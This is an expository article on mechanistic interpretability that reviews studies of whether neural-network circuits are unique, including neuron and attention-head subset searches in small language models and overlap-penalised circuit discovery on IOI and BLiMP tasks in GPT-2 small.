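They also trained a larger network on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and found 3,209 valid circuits while searching only part of the network. This extends the finding beyond truth tables with four rows, but it doesn't give the number of circuits in the whole network, and the circuits counted differ only within the part searched. If the rest of the network had already mostly recognised the digit, the 3,209 circuits could be different ways of passing a nearly complete result to the output. The same difficulty arises with the IOI circuit, whose 26 heads suffice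 only with every MLP block in place.

Nobody can repeat the full enumeration in a language model. Yavuz enumerated only the subsets of small, preselected groups of neurons. Bayat Makou and colleagues take their results in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters as a sign that non-uniqueness persists in language models. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether researchers should adopt stricter criteria or accept several explanations when they only need to predict or control a network.

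### Training choices that affect uniqueness

If some networks have fewer alternative circuits than others, researchers might be able to train networks to have only one. A 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, investigated this with small multilayer perceptrons on Boolean tasks.

In the study, L1 regularization and orthogonalization correlated only weakly with uniqueness, even though a sparser network has fewer working edges and so should offer fewer ways to build a circuit. L1 regularization penalises the total size of the weights and pushes many of them towards zero, while orthogonalization pushes weight vectors towards right angles so that they overlap less. The size of the hidden layers mattered more, and larger layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, in agreement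 with Méloux and colleagues.

Task complexity also strongly predicted the number of valid circuits. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway, yet their circuits became more redundant. Both can happen because a circuit may include edges that have no effect. If one pathway computes the output and many of the other edges make no difference, adding any combination of those edges to the pathway gives another valid circuit. On this reading, a high circuit count on a simple task is a poor guide to the number of mechanisms. Two-input logic gates are about as simple as tasks get, so their circuit counts may not carry over to language models.

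Random variation between training runs also matters, even when the task and architecture are fixed. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a set of hidden neurons after each. Each network had six hidden neurons and learned to track parity, or whether the number of 1s so far is odd (for two inputs, this is XOR). All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

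He and colleagues then tested every subset of the six neurons to see whether it carried the parity. They let a network read three bits, replaced the activations of the chosen neurons with those from a donor run on another three bits, and let the network read three more. The swap succeeded if the final answer was correct for the donor's bits followed by the last three. Relative to the donor run, this is resample ablation of all the other neurons at one moment. The researchers computed the success rate over all 512 cases, since each of the three groups of bits had eight possible values.

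With a threshold of 90%, the smallest sufficient set had two neurons in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Networks with the same architecture and perfect accuracy on the same task can therefore differ in the size of their smallest sufficient set. Because this compares different networks, it doesn't show that any one network has several smallest sets.

The answer can also change during training. In one network, the smallest set shrank from four neurons to three between two saved checkpoints, though accuracy was 100% at both. He and colleagues examined a transition of this kind by moving gradually from one checkpoint's weights to the next. When the best set of the permitted size was no more than 1 percentage point above the threshold, it was the only one to pass. At 2 points above, two sets passed, and at 4 points, three did. A small change in the weights can therefore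 allow other sets of the same size to pass where only one did before, without changing how well the network does the task.

### Attempts to choose among equally accurate circuits

So far, a circuit has only had to match the network on the task's inputs. A more demanding comparison might leave only one circuit. That is the idea behind "Which Circuit is it?", a series of four posts on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous author unruly abstractions.

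The main example is again an XOR network, this time with two hidden layers of two neurons each. The author found several sets of neurons that computed XOR perfectly, and often several choices of edges worked for a single set of neurons. Choosing the circuit with the fewest edges didn't identify a unique circuit, because different circuits tied. Two different circuits of equal size can't contain one another, although both might contain the same smaller circuit.

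To keep the comparison simple, each set of neurons was at first given the most complete choice of edges that worked. Two candidates stood out, numbered 34 and 44. Both matched the network on the four ordinary inputs, so they were then tested on slightly noisy versions of those inputs and on inputs far outside the training data, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), for which the right answer should still be 1.

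Neither noisy nor far-off inputs clearly separated the two leading circuits. Every circuit began to disagree with the network under noise, but the leading two stayed close together.

This network was trained on noisy inputs, so it learned something about XOR away from the four exact points. By contrast, the circuits in a second network, trained with almost no noise, agreed on the four points but behaved very differently elsewhere. The tests therefore distinguished these circuits, but their rankings conflicted. Circuit 44 withstood noise better than circuit 47, while 47 did better on inputs far from the four points. Some circuits outperformed the full network under noise.

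This is a problem for the approach because unfamiliar inputs separated the circuits best in the network whose behaviour on those inputs was largely an accident of training. It's hard to see why agreement with such accidents should identify the circuit that computes XOR. The author draws a similar lesson, that these tests are reliable only to the extent that the full network has learned the task, but calls it suggestive rather than conclusive.

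The third post changes activations inside the network instead of its inputs. When the author set neurons shared by the circuit and the full network to values in their normal range, circuit 34 matched the full network's response slightly better than circuit 44 did. Extreme values were less informative, probably because the neurons' activation function flattens out there, hiding the differences. Altering neurons outside the circuit had little effect within the normal range, but extreme values made every candidate fail. Circuit 34 did better on average, but not by enough to convince the author.

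The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, gives a clearer result. It treats the whole circuit as one block and everything else as its environment, then mixes activations from an ordinary run and a corrupted one. Besides testing the circuit for sufficiency and necessity, the author runs two tests on the environment:

- Completeness: in a corrupted run, does the answer stay wrong when only the environment gets its ordinary activations back?
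- Independence: in an ordinary run, does the answer stay right when only the environment is corrupted?

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but Circuit 34 alone had the highest score on each of the other two criteria. The independence test amounts to resample ablation of everything outside the circuit, so it broke the tie among circuits that all worked under zero ablation by using a different kind of ablation.

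This result warrants caution because it comes from one tiny network and four inputs, and because completeness and independence tend to favour larger circuits. A larger circuit leaves less outside it that could interfere or take over. The whole network would pass both tests perfectly because nothing is outside it.

The tests picked out a winning set of neurons, circuit 34, but not which edges belong in it. All the different choices of edges within the circuit had the same scores, even though some were not contained in one another. This may be built into the tests, which swap the activations of whole neurons, so two circuits with the same neurons undergo the same swaps whichever edges they keep. The author proposes to look next at the network's weights instead of its activations.

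## Testing every subset of a few heads or neurons in language models

Researchers can still test every subset of a dozen or so components in a language model. They choose the components that seem to matter most for a behaviour and measure the effect of every combination. Twelve components have 4,096 subsets, and 14 have 16,384. Researchers can then count all the minimal sets among the chosen components, whereas an ordinary search returns only one or a few.

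The count omits any minimal set that includes even one component from outside the candidates. Researchers also tend to choose candidates by what each does alone, so they can miss components that matter only jointly, like the three edges that Chen and colleagues removed in different combinations. The part left out may be large. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that models recall facts through several paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

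### From Scar to Simba

Yavuz took up a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. It is one of the examples in an essay by Cammarata (2026). *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most individual neurons in modern language models are understandable. In the example, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain, but answers "Simba", the hero, when a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons is removed. The probability of "Scar" is then 0.24, compared with 0.91 when 18 random neurons from the same layers are removed.

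The random control shows that the group matters, but not whether the change needs all 18 neurons or whether other neurons would have worked as well. Yavuz investigated both questions in smaller models with groups of 12 neurons, but did not test the original 18.

Each test question has a right answer and one wrong alternative. The margin is the logit difference between the two, and the effect of a set of neurons is how much the margin falls when Yavuz changes their activations at the last token of the prompt. If the effect is larger than the margin, the answer flips. To choose candidates, Yavuz ranked neurons by estimated effect and measured many of them one at a time. The 12 candidates were the six with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimate, so that neurons with weak individual effects had some chance of being included.

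Yavuz first checked minimality by removing one neuron at a time from a set, then switched to requiring that no proper subset works. Hadad and colleagues call the first criterion local minimality and the second subset-minimality. Checking the second requires no extra measurements once every subset has been measured.

### Hundreds of minimal sets for a signal without content

Yavuz's first study used Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Zero-ablating all 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zero-ablating 12 random neurons had almost no effect. No subset removed even half the margin, so none could flip an answer. Yavuz therefore counted a set as effective if it had a given share of the full group's effect.

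With the required share set at one half, each question had between 15 and 306 minimal effective sets, out of at most 924. The neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive. Their sum accounted for 99% of the variation between subsets, and no pair interacted by more than the study's interaction threshold. The many alternatives therefore arise because a required share of one half is loose, as in the five-head example, and are no sign of backup neurons.

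Eight of the ten questions also had pairs of effective sets with no neurons in common. If every neuron's contribution were positive and the contributions simply added up, two disjoint sets could not both exceed half the total. Small departures from additivity, or a few neurons with negative contributions, must therefore have helped both sets pass the threshold. A somewhat higher threshold would probably have left no disjoint pairs.

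Yavuz then replaced the same 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions. The median change in the margin was between 0 and 1%, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter. Mean ablation also had almost no effect. Both interventions had little effect because the neurons' activations are nearly the same on every question. The activations had a median size of 2.53 but typically differed by only 0.12 from their average over the other questions.

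Zero ablation had therefore removed a nearly constant signal on which the answer depends, and Yavuz found no evidence that it removed anything specific to Paris. Wang and colleagues raised this problem when they chose mean ablation over zero ablation. The 306 minimal sets are thus 306 ways to remove half of this constant signal. Under resample ablation, the whole group has almost no effect, so there is little effect to divide among its subsets.

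The usual checks would not have revealed this. The group beat the random control, and when Yavuz applied it unchanged to ten new questions, it lowered their margins by 24%. One neuron in layer 14 had the strongest single effect on all ten original questions, and still did when Yavuz swapped the order of the options. A constant signal would also make the neuron important on every question, so this consistency is not enough to show a reliable mechanism for recalling capitals.

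### Small sets that flip a two-step answer

Yavuz's second study used two-step questions in which the wrong alternative is the intermediate answer, which Yavuz calls the bridge. For example, answering "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" requires identifying the main character, Simba (the bridge), and then the killer of Simba's father, Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions for three models of between one and two billion parameters. The models answered nearly all the single-step questions correctly but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. Yavuz analysed those with a margin of at least 1 logit for which the model also answered both single steps correctly.

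This time Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a prompt that asks only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", whose correct answer is the bridge. Yavuz calls this patching, and it is resample ablation with a deliberately chosen source. Patching all 12 neurons flipped most answers, while patching 12 random neurons never flipped one. A flipping set is a set of neurons that flips the answer when patched.

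| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions analysed | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Size of the smallest flipping set for each of these | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| Questions with two disjoint flipping sets | 3 | 7 | 7 |

No question needed all 12 neurons. The Lion King question needed four in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. Effects grew gradually as Yavuz patched more neurons, though some sets worked much better than others of the same size.

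The counts of disjoint sets depend on small differences near the threshold. Yavuz ran this study in low-precision arithmetic, and repeated measurements differed by up to 0.5 logits. Exact ties between the two answers were common, and a revision that stopped counting them as flips reduced the Qwen figure from four questions to three. Yavuz identified the disjoint sets by their margins and did not check that the model would write the bridge. For the Lion King question in Qwen, Yavuz did check four flipping sets of four neurons each. All four produced "Simba", but they all contained the same two neurons, so they were not disjoint.

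Unlike the capital-city results, some of these alternatives can't be explained by a loose threshold alone. On the seven questions common to all three models, patching the full group in Gemma lowered the margin by a median of 1.80 times its original size, so the drop was less than twice the margin on at least four of them. Yet five of the seven had two disjoint flipping sets, whose separate effects must add up to more than twice the margin. On at least two questions, then, either the two sets had a smaller effect together than the sum of their separate effects, or other neurons in the group offset part of their effect. The first explanation fits Yavuz's finding of mild redundancy, in which subsets had, on average, only about 80% of the effect predicted by adding up their members' effects.

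Patching worked partly by supplying the bridge and partly by disrupting the right answer. It raised the logit of the bridge by a median of 4.1 and lowered that of the right answer by 3.7, but activations from a different two-step question also reduced the margin by 85 to 92%. When Yavuz patched the 12 neurons chosen for one question in a second question, using the second question's own first step as the source, the margin fell by only 9 to 18%.

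### Confidence and the limit of twelve candidates

Yavuz noticed that disjoint flipping sets were more common when the model's answer had a smaller logit margin. The full groups flipped 28 answers across the three models. Disjoint flipping sets existed for 13 of the 15 answers with margins below 4 logits, and for 4 of the 13 with larger margins. Yavuz presents this as exploratory, because the cut-off of 4 came from looking at the Qwen results and the questions also differ in other ways.

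One reason to expect such a link is that a set must overcome the whole margin to flip the answer. A more confident answer has a larger margin, which usually leaves less room for disjoint sets. The pattern therefore need not mean that models store confident answers differently.

The number of candidate neurons also matters, because two disjoint flipping sets can't fit among 12 if the smallest has seven or more. This was the case for the Lion King question in both Llama and Gemma, and in Gemma it was the only flipped question without disjoint sets. Searching among more neurons might have turned up a pair, so the result for that question isn't evidence that the model has only one way to get from Simba to Scar.

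### Changing an answer and keeping it

Intervening on a flipping set changes the model's answer while the rest of the model runs as usual, whereas a circuit must preserve the answer when everything else is ablated. Two disjoint flipping sets therefore do not show that the model has two separate circuits.

Flipping sets are blocking sets in which neurons are removed by patching. If the model is monotone and a question has two disjoint flipping sets, any circuit for that question needs at least one neuron from each. Disjoint flipping sets therefore put a lower limit on the size of a circuit, but they don't show that the question has two circuits, disjoint or overlapping.

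The size of a minimal flipping set is more informative about uniqueness, because a monotone network with a minimal flipping set of k members has at least k minimal circuits. On 20 of the 28 questions, the smallest flipping set had two or more neurons. If the model is monotone under a test that patches all MLP neurons outside a chosen set at the last token, each of those questions should have at least two minimal sets of MLP neurons that preserve the answer. Yavuz did not run that test.

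Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together across ten million prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. One group consists of six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". The six layers contain 86,016 MLP neurons in total. Shilov and colleagues set all of these to zero at the last token, except the six and four others that are important on a wide range of prompts, and then tried all 64 subsets of the six.

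They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 if the model's next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. These are averages over 100 prompts:

| Neurons kept, by layer | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 14 alone | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Suppose a set is sufficient if the divergence stays below 0.1. Any five of the six neurons are then sufficient, so no single neuron is indispensable. Since the empty set is not sufficient, there must be more than one minimal set, and this conclusion doesn't depend on monotonicity. The neurons in layers 5 and 14 form one minimal set. At least one other excludes the layer 14 neuron, even though that neuron is the strongest of the six by itself.

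With a looser limit of 0.5, some minimal sets are disjoint. The neurons in layers 5 and 12 form one, and the neuron in layer 14 forms another with at least two of the three remaining neurons. Shilov and colleagues describe the group's behavior as a kind of redundant voting, in which the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another. This doesn't hold for every group they found. In a group that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

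Their test was also limited, because it left the attention heads and the MLP blocks in all other layers intact. The alternatives are therefore only different ways to fill a gap in six layers.

### One pair of heads out of 10,296

He and colleagues tested attention heads instead of neurons, and used thousands of prompts. They studied IOI in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same size and design from Stanford's Mistral project. The five differ from one another only in their random training seed.

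Each test uses two prompts that are identical except for the repeated name, so they have different correct answers. He and colleagues ran the model on one prompt but replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the last token with their outputs on the other prompt. The swap succeeds if the model then prefers the other prompt's answer, so a successful set changes an answer, as in Yavuz's second study.

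For each model, they took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tried all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts, for a total of 33.6 million swaps. A subset passes a 90% threshold if it succeeds on more than 90% of the pairs.

| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest size at 90% | Smallest size at 95% | Smallest set at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
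| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 9.0 |

All six models choose the right name at least 98.9% of the time. As with the 30 recurrent networks that He and colleagues trained on parity, equal accuracy doesn't guarantee smallest sets of equal size. At 95%, the size differs even between models that differ only in their seed. It can also change within one model during training. In the seed 21 model, it went from two heads to three and back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed at 98.5% or more.

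Searching only 14 candidate heads could have missed other small sets, so He and colleagues also tested every single head and every pair among all 144. In each of the five seed models, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs passed the 90% threshold, and no single head did. The smallest set of last-token heads is therefore unique across the whole network in these models. In GPT-2 small, no pair came close to the threshold, so three is the smallest size. Its set of three was shown to be unique only among the 364 triples that the 14 candidates can form, out of 487,344 in the model. The minimum size of four at the 95% threshold was likewise shown only for sets drawn from those candidates.

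A set can look unique only because the threshold falls just below its score, as happened in one of the recurrent networks. This could also explain the results for seeds 49 and 343, whose best pairs exceed 90% by less than a percentage point. But it can't explain the results for the other three seeds. The best pair for seed 81 succeeds 97.5% of the time, and every other pair in that model succeeds at most 90% of the time.

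### What the three heads in GPT-2 small do

Heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 are three of the four S-inhibition heads in the circuit of Wang and colleagues. The set doesn't need to include any name movers, because the swap leaves the rest of the model running and the name movers can still respond to the S-inhibition heads.

If the second prompt is treated as the clean one, He and colleagues are restoring a few heads in a corrupted run, which is the looser test of sufficiency. This explains how three heads can pass when Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26. The three heads can control which name the model gives, but the test doesn't show that they could produce the name with all the other heads ablated.

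The small set also implies several circuits of the stricter kind if the model is monotone, meaning that adding heads to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Here a set of heads is sufficient if the model still prefers the right name on at least half the prompts when all other heads take their last-token outputs from the other prompt. Swapping all three S-inhibition heads leaves the model right on fewer than 10% of prompts, but swapping any two leaves it right on at least 53%. The three heads are therefore a minimal blocking set, and under monotonicity there are at least three minimal circuits, each containing a different one of the three heads and neither of the others. Monotonicity is doubtful here because GPT-2 small has negative heads. Even so, finding a unique smallest set of heads that changes the answer doesn't show that only one circuit can produce it.

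### Loose and strict thresholds

Yavuz found up to hundreds of alternative sets, while He and colleagues found a single smallest set. Much of the difference probably comes from how much each study required of a set. Half the effect of 12 neurons is easy to reach with many different combinations, and a two-step answer with a small margin is also fairly easy to flip. Changing the answer on more than 90% of 2,048 prompt pairs is much harder, and only one pair of heads in each seed model did so.

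The number of prompts matters as well as the percentage. Yavuz counted sets separately for each question, so a set could qualify because of some peculiarity of a single prompt. A set that works in one context can fail in others. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes small sets of components that reproduce one prediction when everything else at that position is zero. When only one of these sets was kept at a position in another context, the model produced neither the original token nor the right one for the new context 89% of the time. Requiring one set to work across thousands of prompts rules out many such sets, although the IOI prompts all come from 12 templates.

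Yavuz counted minimal sets of every size, while the uniqueness result of He and colleagues concerns only the smallest. A unique smallest set can coexist with larger minimal sets, as in the five-head example at threshold 10. Each seed model could also have larger sets of heads that change the answer without containing the winning pair. Testing all pairs can't rule these out, and there are nearly half a million combinations of three heads alone.

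## Searching a language model for circuits that share few edges

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, too many for researchers to test every subset as they can with 14 heads. Chen and colleagues instead repeat one search many times, steering later runs away from the edges selected in earlier ones. If a behaviour had only one circuit, the later runs should fail or return much the same edges.

### A learnable switch for every edge

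The search extends DiscoGP, which Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. DiscoGP leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a mask, a set of on/off switches. The original method can mask individual weights as well as edges, but Chen and colleagues mask only edges.

Each edge e has a learnable number lₑ. At every training step, the program draws two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1 and computes

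sₑ = σ( (lₑ − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and τ is a fixed temperature. If sₑ is above 0.5, the switch mₑ is 1 and the edge works normally. Otherwise mₑ is 0 and the edge carries only zeros. The random term follows a logistic distribution, so the edge is on with probability σ(lₑ) for any τ.

A switch that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient for training, so DiscoGP uses a straight-through estimator. The network runs with the hard switch mₑ, while the gradient calculation treats mₑ as the smooth value sₑ. Gradient descent can then raise lₑ for useful edges and lower it for the rest.

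Three loss terms define "useful". In the formulas, C is the circuit, M ∖ C is its complement, E is the set of all edges, and ŷᵢ is the full model's answer to prompt xᵢ.

- Fidelity: L_fidelity = −Σᵢ log p_C(ŷᵢ | xᵢ). This is small when the circuit, running alone, gives the full model's answers with high probability.
- Sparsity: L_sparsity = (1/|E|) Σₑ σ(lₑ). Since σ(lₑ) is the probability that edge e is on, this is the expected share of edges in the circuit.
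- Completeness: L_complete = −Σᵢ Σₖ (1/K) log p_{M∖C}(yₖ | xᵢ), where y₁ to y_K are the possible answers. This is smallest when the complement gives every answer the same probability.

The completeness term rewards the search for including any edge whose removal breaks the rest of the network, even if that edge does nothing specific to the task. So when the complement performs at chance, that is partly because the search selected for it, and we should expect bottlenecks near the input to recur across circuits.

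Yu and colleagues chose zeros over patched activations because they think patching leaves too much of the original signal. On IOI, the signal on an edge after interchange ablation had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 to the original, where 1 means the same direction. Replacing the prompt with an unrelated sentence gave 0.597. This is limited evidence against patching, because a corrupted prompt differs from the original only in its names, and the small remaining difference may be just the information that the task needs. But the choice between zeros and patching has large effects. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, a circuit found by the ACDC algorithm was right on 51.6% of IOI prompts, while an edge-only DiscoGP circuit of similar size was right on 100%.

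### A price on edges already used

To find an alternative, Chen and colleagues take the set R of edges that earlier circuits selected and add a fourth term:

L_overlap(R) = (1/|E|) Σ_{e∈R} σ(lₑ)

The search then minimises

L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap(R)

where the λs set the weight of each term. They call the procedure Overlap-Aware Sheaf Repulsion.

The new term has the same form as the sparsity term but counts only the edges in R. Each unit of probability adds λ_s/|E| to the loss for an edge outside R and (λ_s + λ_o)/|E| for an edge in R. The search can still keep an edge in R if dropping it would increase the fidelity or completeness loss by more than it reduces these penalties.

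### Pairs of circuits on nine tasks

The main result is the pair of IOI sheaves introduced earlier, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289, which share 96 edges (an IoU of 4.1%). This overlap is very small, and Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance, but it is about twice the average for random sets of these sizes. Two such sets would share about 46 edges on average (1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491), for an IoU of 1.9%. The standard deviation for random sets is between 6 and 7 edges, so luck can't explain the excess.

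The other tasks come from BLiMP and Docstring. BLiMP is a collection of sentence pairs that test grammar. For example, one pair tests whether "This woman sees these" continues with "eyes" or "eye". In the Docstring task, the model predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function. The last column of the table comes from two runs without an overlap penalty that differed only in their random seed.

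| Task | Accuracy of the two penalised sheaves | IoU with penalty | IoU from seeds alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% |
| BLiMP agreement | 96.8%, 92.6% | 5.1% | 26.4% |
| Gender of "herself" or "himself" | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% |
| Number of "herself" or "themselves" | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% |
| Determiner and noun | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% |
| Same, irregular noun | 100%, 99.0% | 6.2% | 19.7% |
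| Same, with adjective | 98.5%, 97.0% | 7.5% | 23.5% |
| Same, both | 100%, 99.0% | 6.4% | 25.9% |
| Docstring | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% |

Even without the penalty, two runs of one method on the same model and task share only about a fifth to a quarter of their combined edges. The penalty lowers the overlap further, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

The sheaves overlap much more in their nodes than in their edges. Sheaf A uses 67.7% of the nodes in the graph and sheaf B uses 73.0%, with an IoU of 64.2%. Random sets of those sizes would have an IoU of about 54%. The graph has separate nodes for parts of a head, such as its query and value. On the Docstring task, the node IoU is 93.0%. The two sheaves largely connect the same nodes in different ways, so a study that compared only lists of heads and MLP blocks would find far more agreement than one that compared edges.

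Circuits can be wired differently and still implement the same method. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that changing the prompt statistics while keeping the task fixed produced circuits that looked specialised but did not differ in function.

### What twenty circuits have in common

Chen and colleagues then found 20 sheaves for each task with the penalty and another 20 without it, varying only the seed. All 40 IOI sheaves were at least 98.8% accurate. They averaged 987 edges without the penalty and 929 with it.

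Only 20 edges appeared in every unpenalised IOI sheaf, and only 11 in every penalised one. Across the nine tasks, the shared set ranged from 17 to 50 edges without the penalty and from 9 to 37 with it. Chen and colleagues conclude that more runs do not converge on a common core.

They support this partly with a "mutual IoU", the number of edges in all 20 sheaves divided by the number in any of them. For IOI it is 0.30% without the penalty and 0.15% with it. But this ratio can only stay the same or fall as sheaves accumulate, because each new one can remove edges from the intersection and add edges to the union. A better comparison is with random sets of the same sizes:

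| IOI sheaves compared | Shared edges expected by chance | Shared, seeds alone | Shared, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 292 | 213 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 128 | 105 |
| 5 | below 0.001 | 64 | 41 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 32 | 25 |
| 16 | practically 0 | 23 | 11 |
| 20 | practically 0 | 20 | 11 |

For 20 random sets, the expected number of shared edges is about 10⁻²⁶. Exceeding chance is a low standard, because any working circuit has to connect the input to the output and some edges are hard to avoid. Still, 11 edges appear in all 20 sheaves even though the search favored dropping them, and the last four runs did not reduce that number. The search seems to have converged on a small core. An appendix to the same paper takes a similar view, describing the shared edges as "highly robust or essentially indispensable components".

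The edges outside the core are also spread unevenly. GPT-2 small has enough edges for twenty separate circuits of 929 edges, which would need about 18,600. The penalised sheaves used only 7,382 different edges, about half as many as random sets would have covered. Only 141 of the 824 edges in the last sheaf were new. The searches seem to keep selecting edges from the same quarter of the network, even when reuse is penalised.

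The pattern also holds in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, where between 4 and 87 edges appear in all 20 penalised sheaves, depending on the task. These sheaves averaged only 80% to 93% accuracy, so they are weaker candidates for circuits.

### A circuit of three edges

Chen and colleagues next tested whether the shared edges could do IOI by themselves. They took the edges common to a growing number of penalised sheaves, discarded any that lay on no path from input to output, and set everything else to zero. When only the final 11 shared edges remained, accuracy was still above 90%.

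All 20 penalised sheaves contain these 11 edges, which are sufficient at a threshold of 90%, so none of the 20 is minimal at that threshold. Each consists of the same small circuit plus a different set of roughly 900 edges, and the low overlap comes from those added edges.

The result could be different at a threshold of 99%. The added edges raise accuracy from a little over 90% to between 98.8% and 100%, and different groups of edges may do this in different ways. Testing this would require removing edges from each sheaf until no more could be removed, then comparing the edges that remain. Chen and colleagues don't report doing this, and they accept that the extra edges may be partly noise.

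Sheaves A and B are not among these 20, since none of the 20 has 1,158 or 1,289 edges. But they also fit the idea of a shared core, because both complements fail. In a monotone network, this means that each sheaf would fail without the 96 edges they share.

From the 11 edges, Chen and colleagues searched exhaustively for the most compact circuit that still did the task. They found one with three edges, which chooses the right name 86.7% of the time with everything else at zero:

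- e₁, from the input to the first MLP block
- e₂, from the first MLP block to the value input of head 10.7
- e₃, from head 10.7 to the output

These are the three edges from the earlier discussion of blocking sets. The full results of removing them from the intact model are:

| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy on IOI |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| e₁ | 99.9% |
| e₂ | 99.9% |
| e₃ | 99.8% |
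| e₁ and e₂ | 31.3% |
| e₁ and e₃ | 31.4% |
| e₂ and e₃ | 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The full model still does the task when any one of the three edges is removed, so none of them is indispensable to it. Chen and colleagues describe this as a fact about the three-edge sheaf, but the table covers removals from the full model. Within the sheaf, every edge is essential because the three form a single chain, and removing any one of them leaves the output with no information about the prompt.

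The chain also makes the table hard to understand. If the full model depended on the chain, cutting one link should do as much damage as cutting all three. If the model had another route to the answer, cutting a second link of the broken chain should do little further damage. Instead, the first cut has almost no effect and the second lowers performance by 68 percentage points. Three parallel routes, any two of which were enough, would explain this pattern, but these edges are not parallel.

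The edges have other uses, which might explain some of the pattern. For example, every later component that reads the first MLP block depends partly on e₁. But other uses explain little of the pattern for e₂ and e₃. Once e₃ is removed, e₂ can affect the output only through what head 10.7 passes to the few components after it. That influence seems unlikely to account for 68 points when removing e₂ alone lowers performance by 0.1.

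The low scores are also strange because a model that had lost all information about the names would be right about half the time. At 31%, the model scores the repeated name higher on more than two thirds of the prompts, so it is still using information about the names but usually giving the wrong one. Chen and colleagues don't explain this. A useful first check would be to repeat the removals and report the logit difference on each prompt, which would show whether the first removal had already brought the model close to failure.

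Banning all three edges from the search gave stronger evidence that they form a core than the single removals did. When Chen and colleagues did this, DiscoGP found no circuit above 80% on IOI as a whole, and it succeeded only after they split the task by sentence template. The failure on the whole task counts against their claim that even a weak form of the one-circuit assumption has failed, although a failed search can't prove that no such circuit exists.

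### How a negative head can give the right answer

Head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues. When they replaced its direct contribution to the logits with one from a prompt with unrelated names, the logit difference rose. So in the intact model, e₃ carries a signal that works against the right answer. Yet in the three-edge circuit, it is the only edge that reaches the output.

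The missing edges probably explain this. The circuit has an edge into the head's value but none into its query or key. Without input, neither the query nor the key varies across positions, so the head attends evenly to the whole prompt. "John" occurs twice in the standard example and "Mary" once, so "John" receives twice as much attention in total.

McDougall and colleagues measured the head's effect along this path, from a token through the first MLP block and the head's value to the logits. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the token the head reads is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. In the three-edge circuit, the head should therefore lower "John" about twice as much as "Mary", which leaves "Mary" ahead. On this account, the circuit solves IOI by counting names and suppressing the more frequent one. Chen and colleagues do not test this, but if it is right, the circuit should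 switch to "John" when the prompt mentions "Mary" three times and "John" twice.

In the intact model, by contrast, the head's query does receive input, including the model's current prediction. In a test based on the head's weights, McDougall and colleagues found that for 95.7% of the vocabulary, predicting a token makes the head attend most strongly to that same token. On IOI the name movers predict "Mary", so the head attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. The same head would thus oppose the right answer in the full model and produce it in the three-edge circuit.

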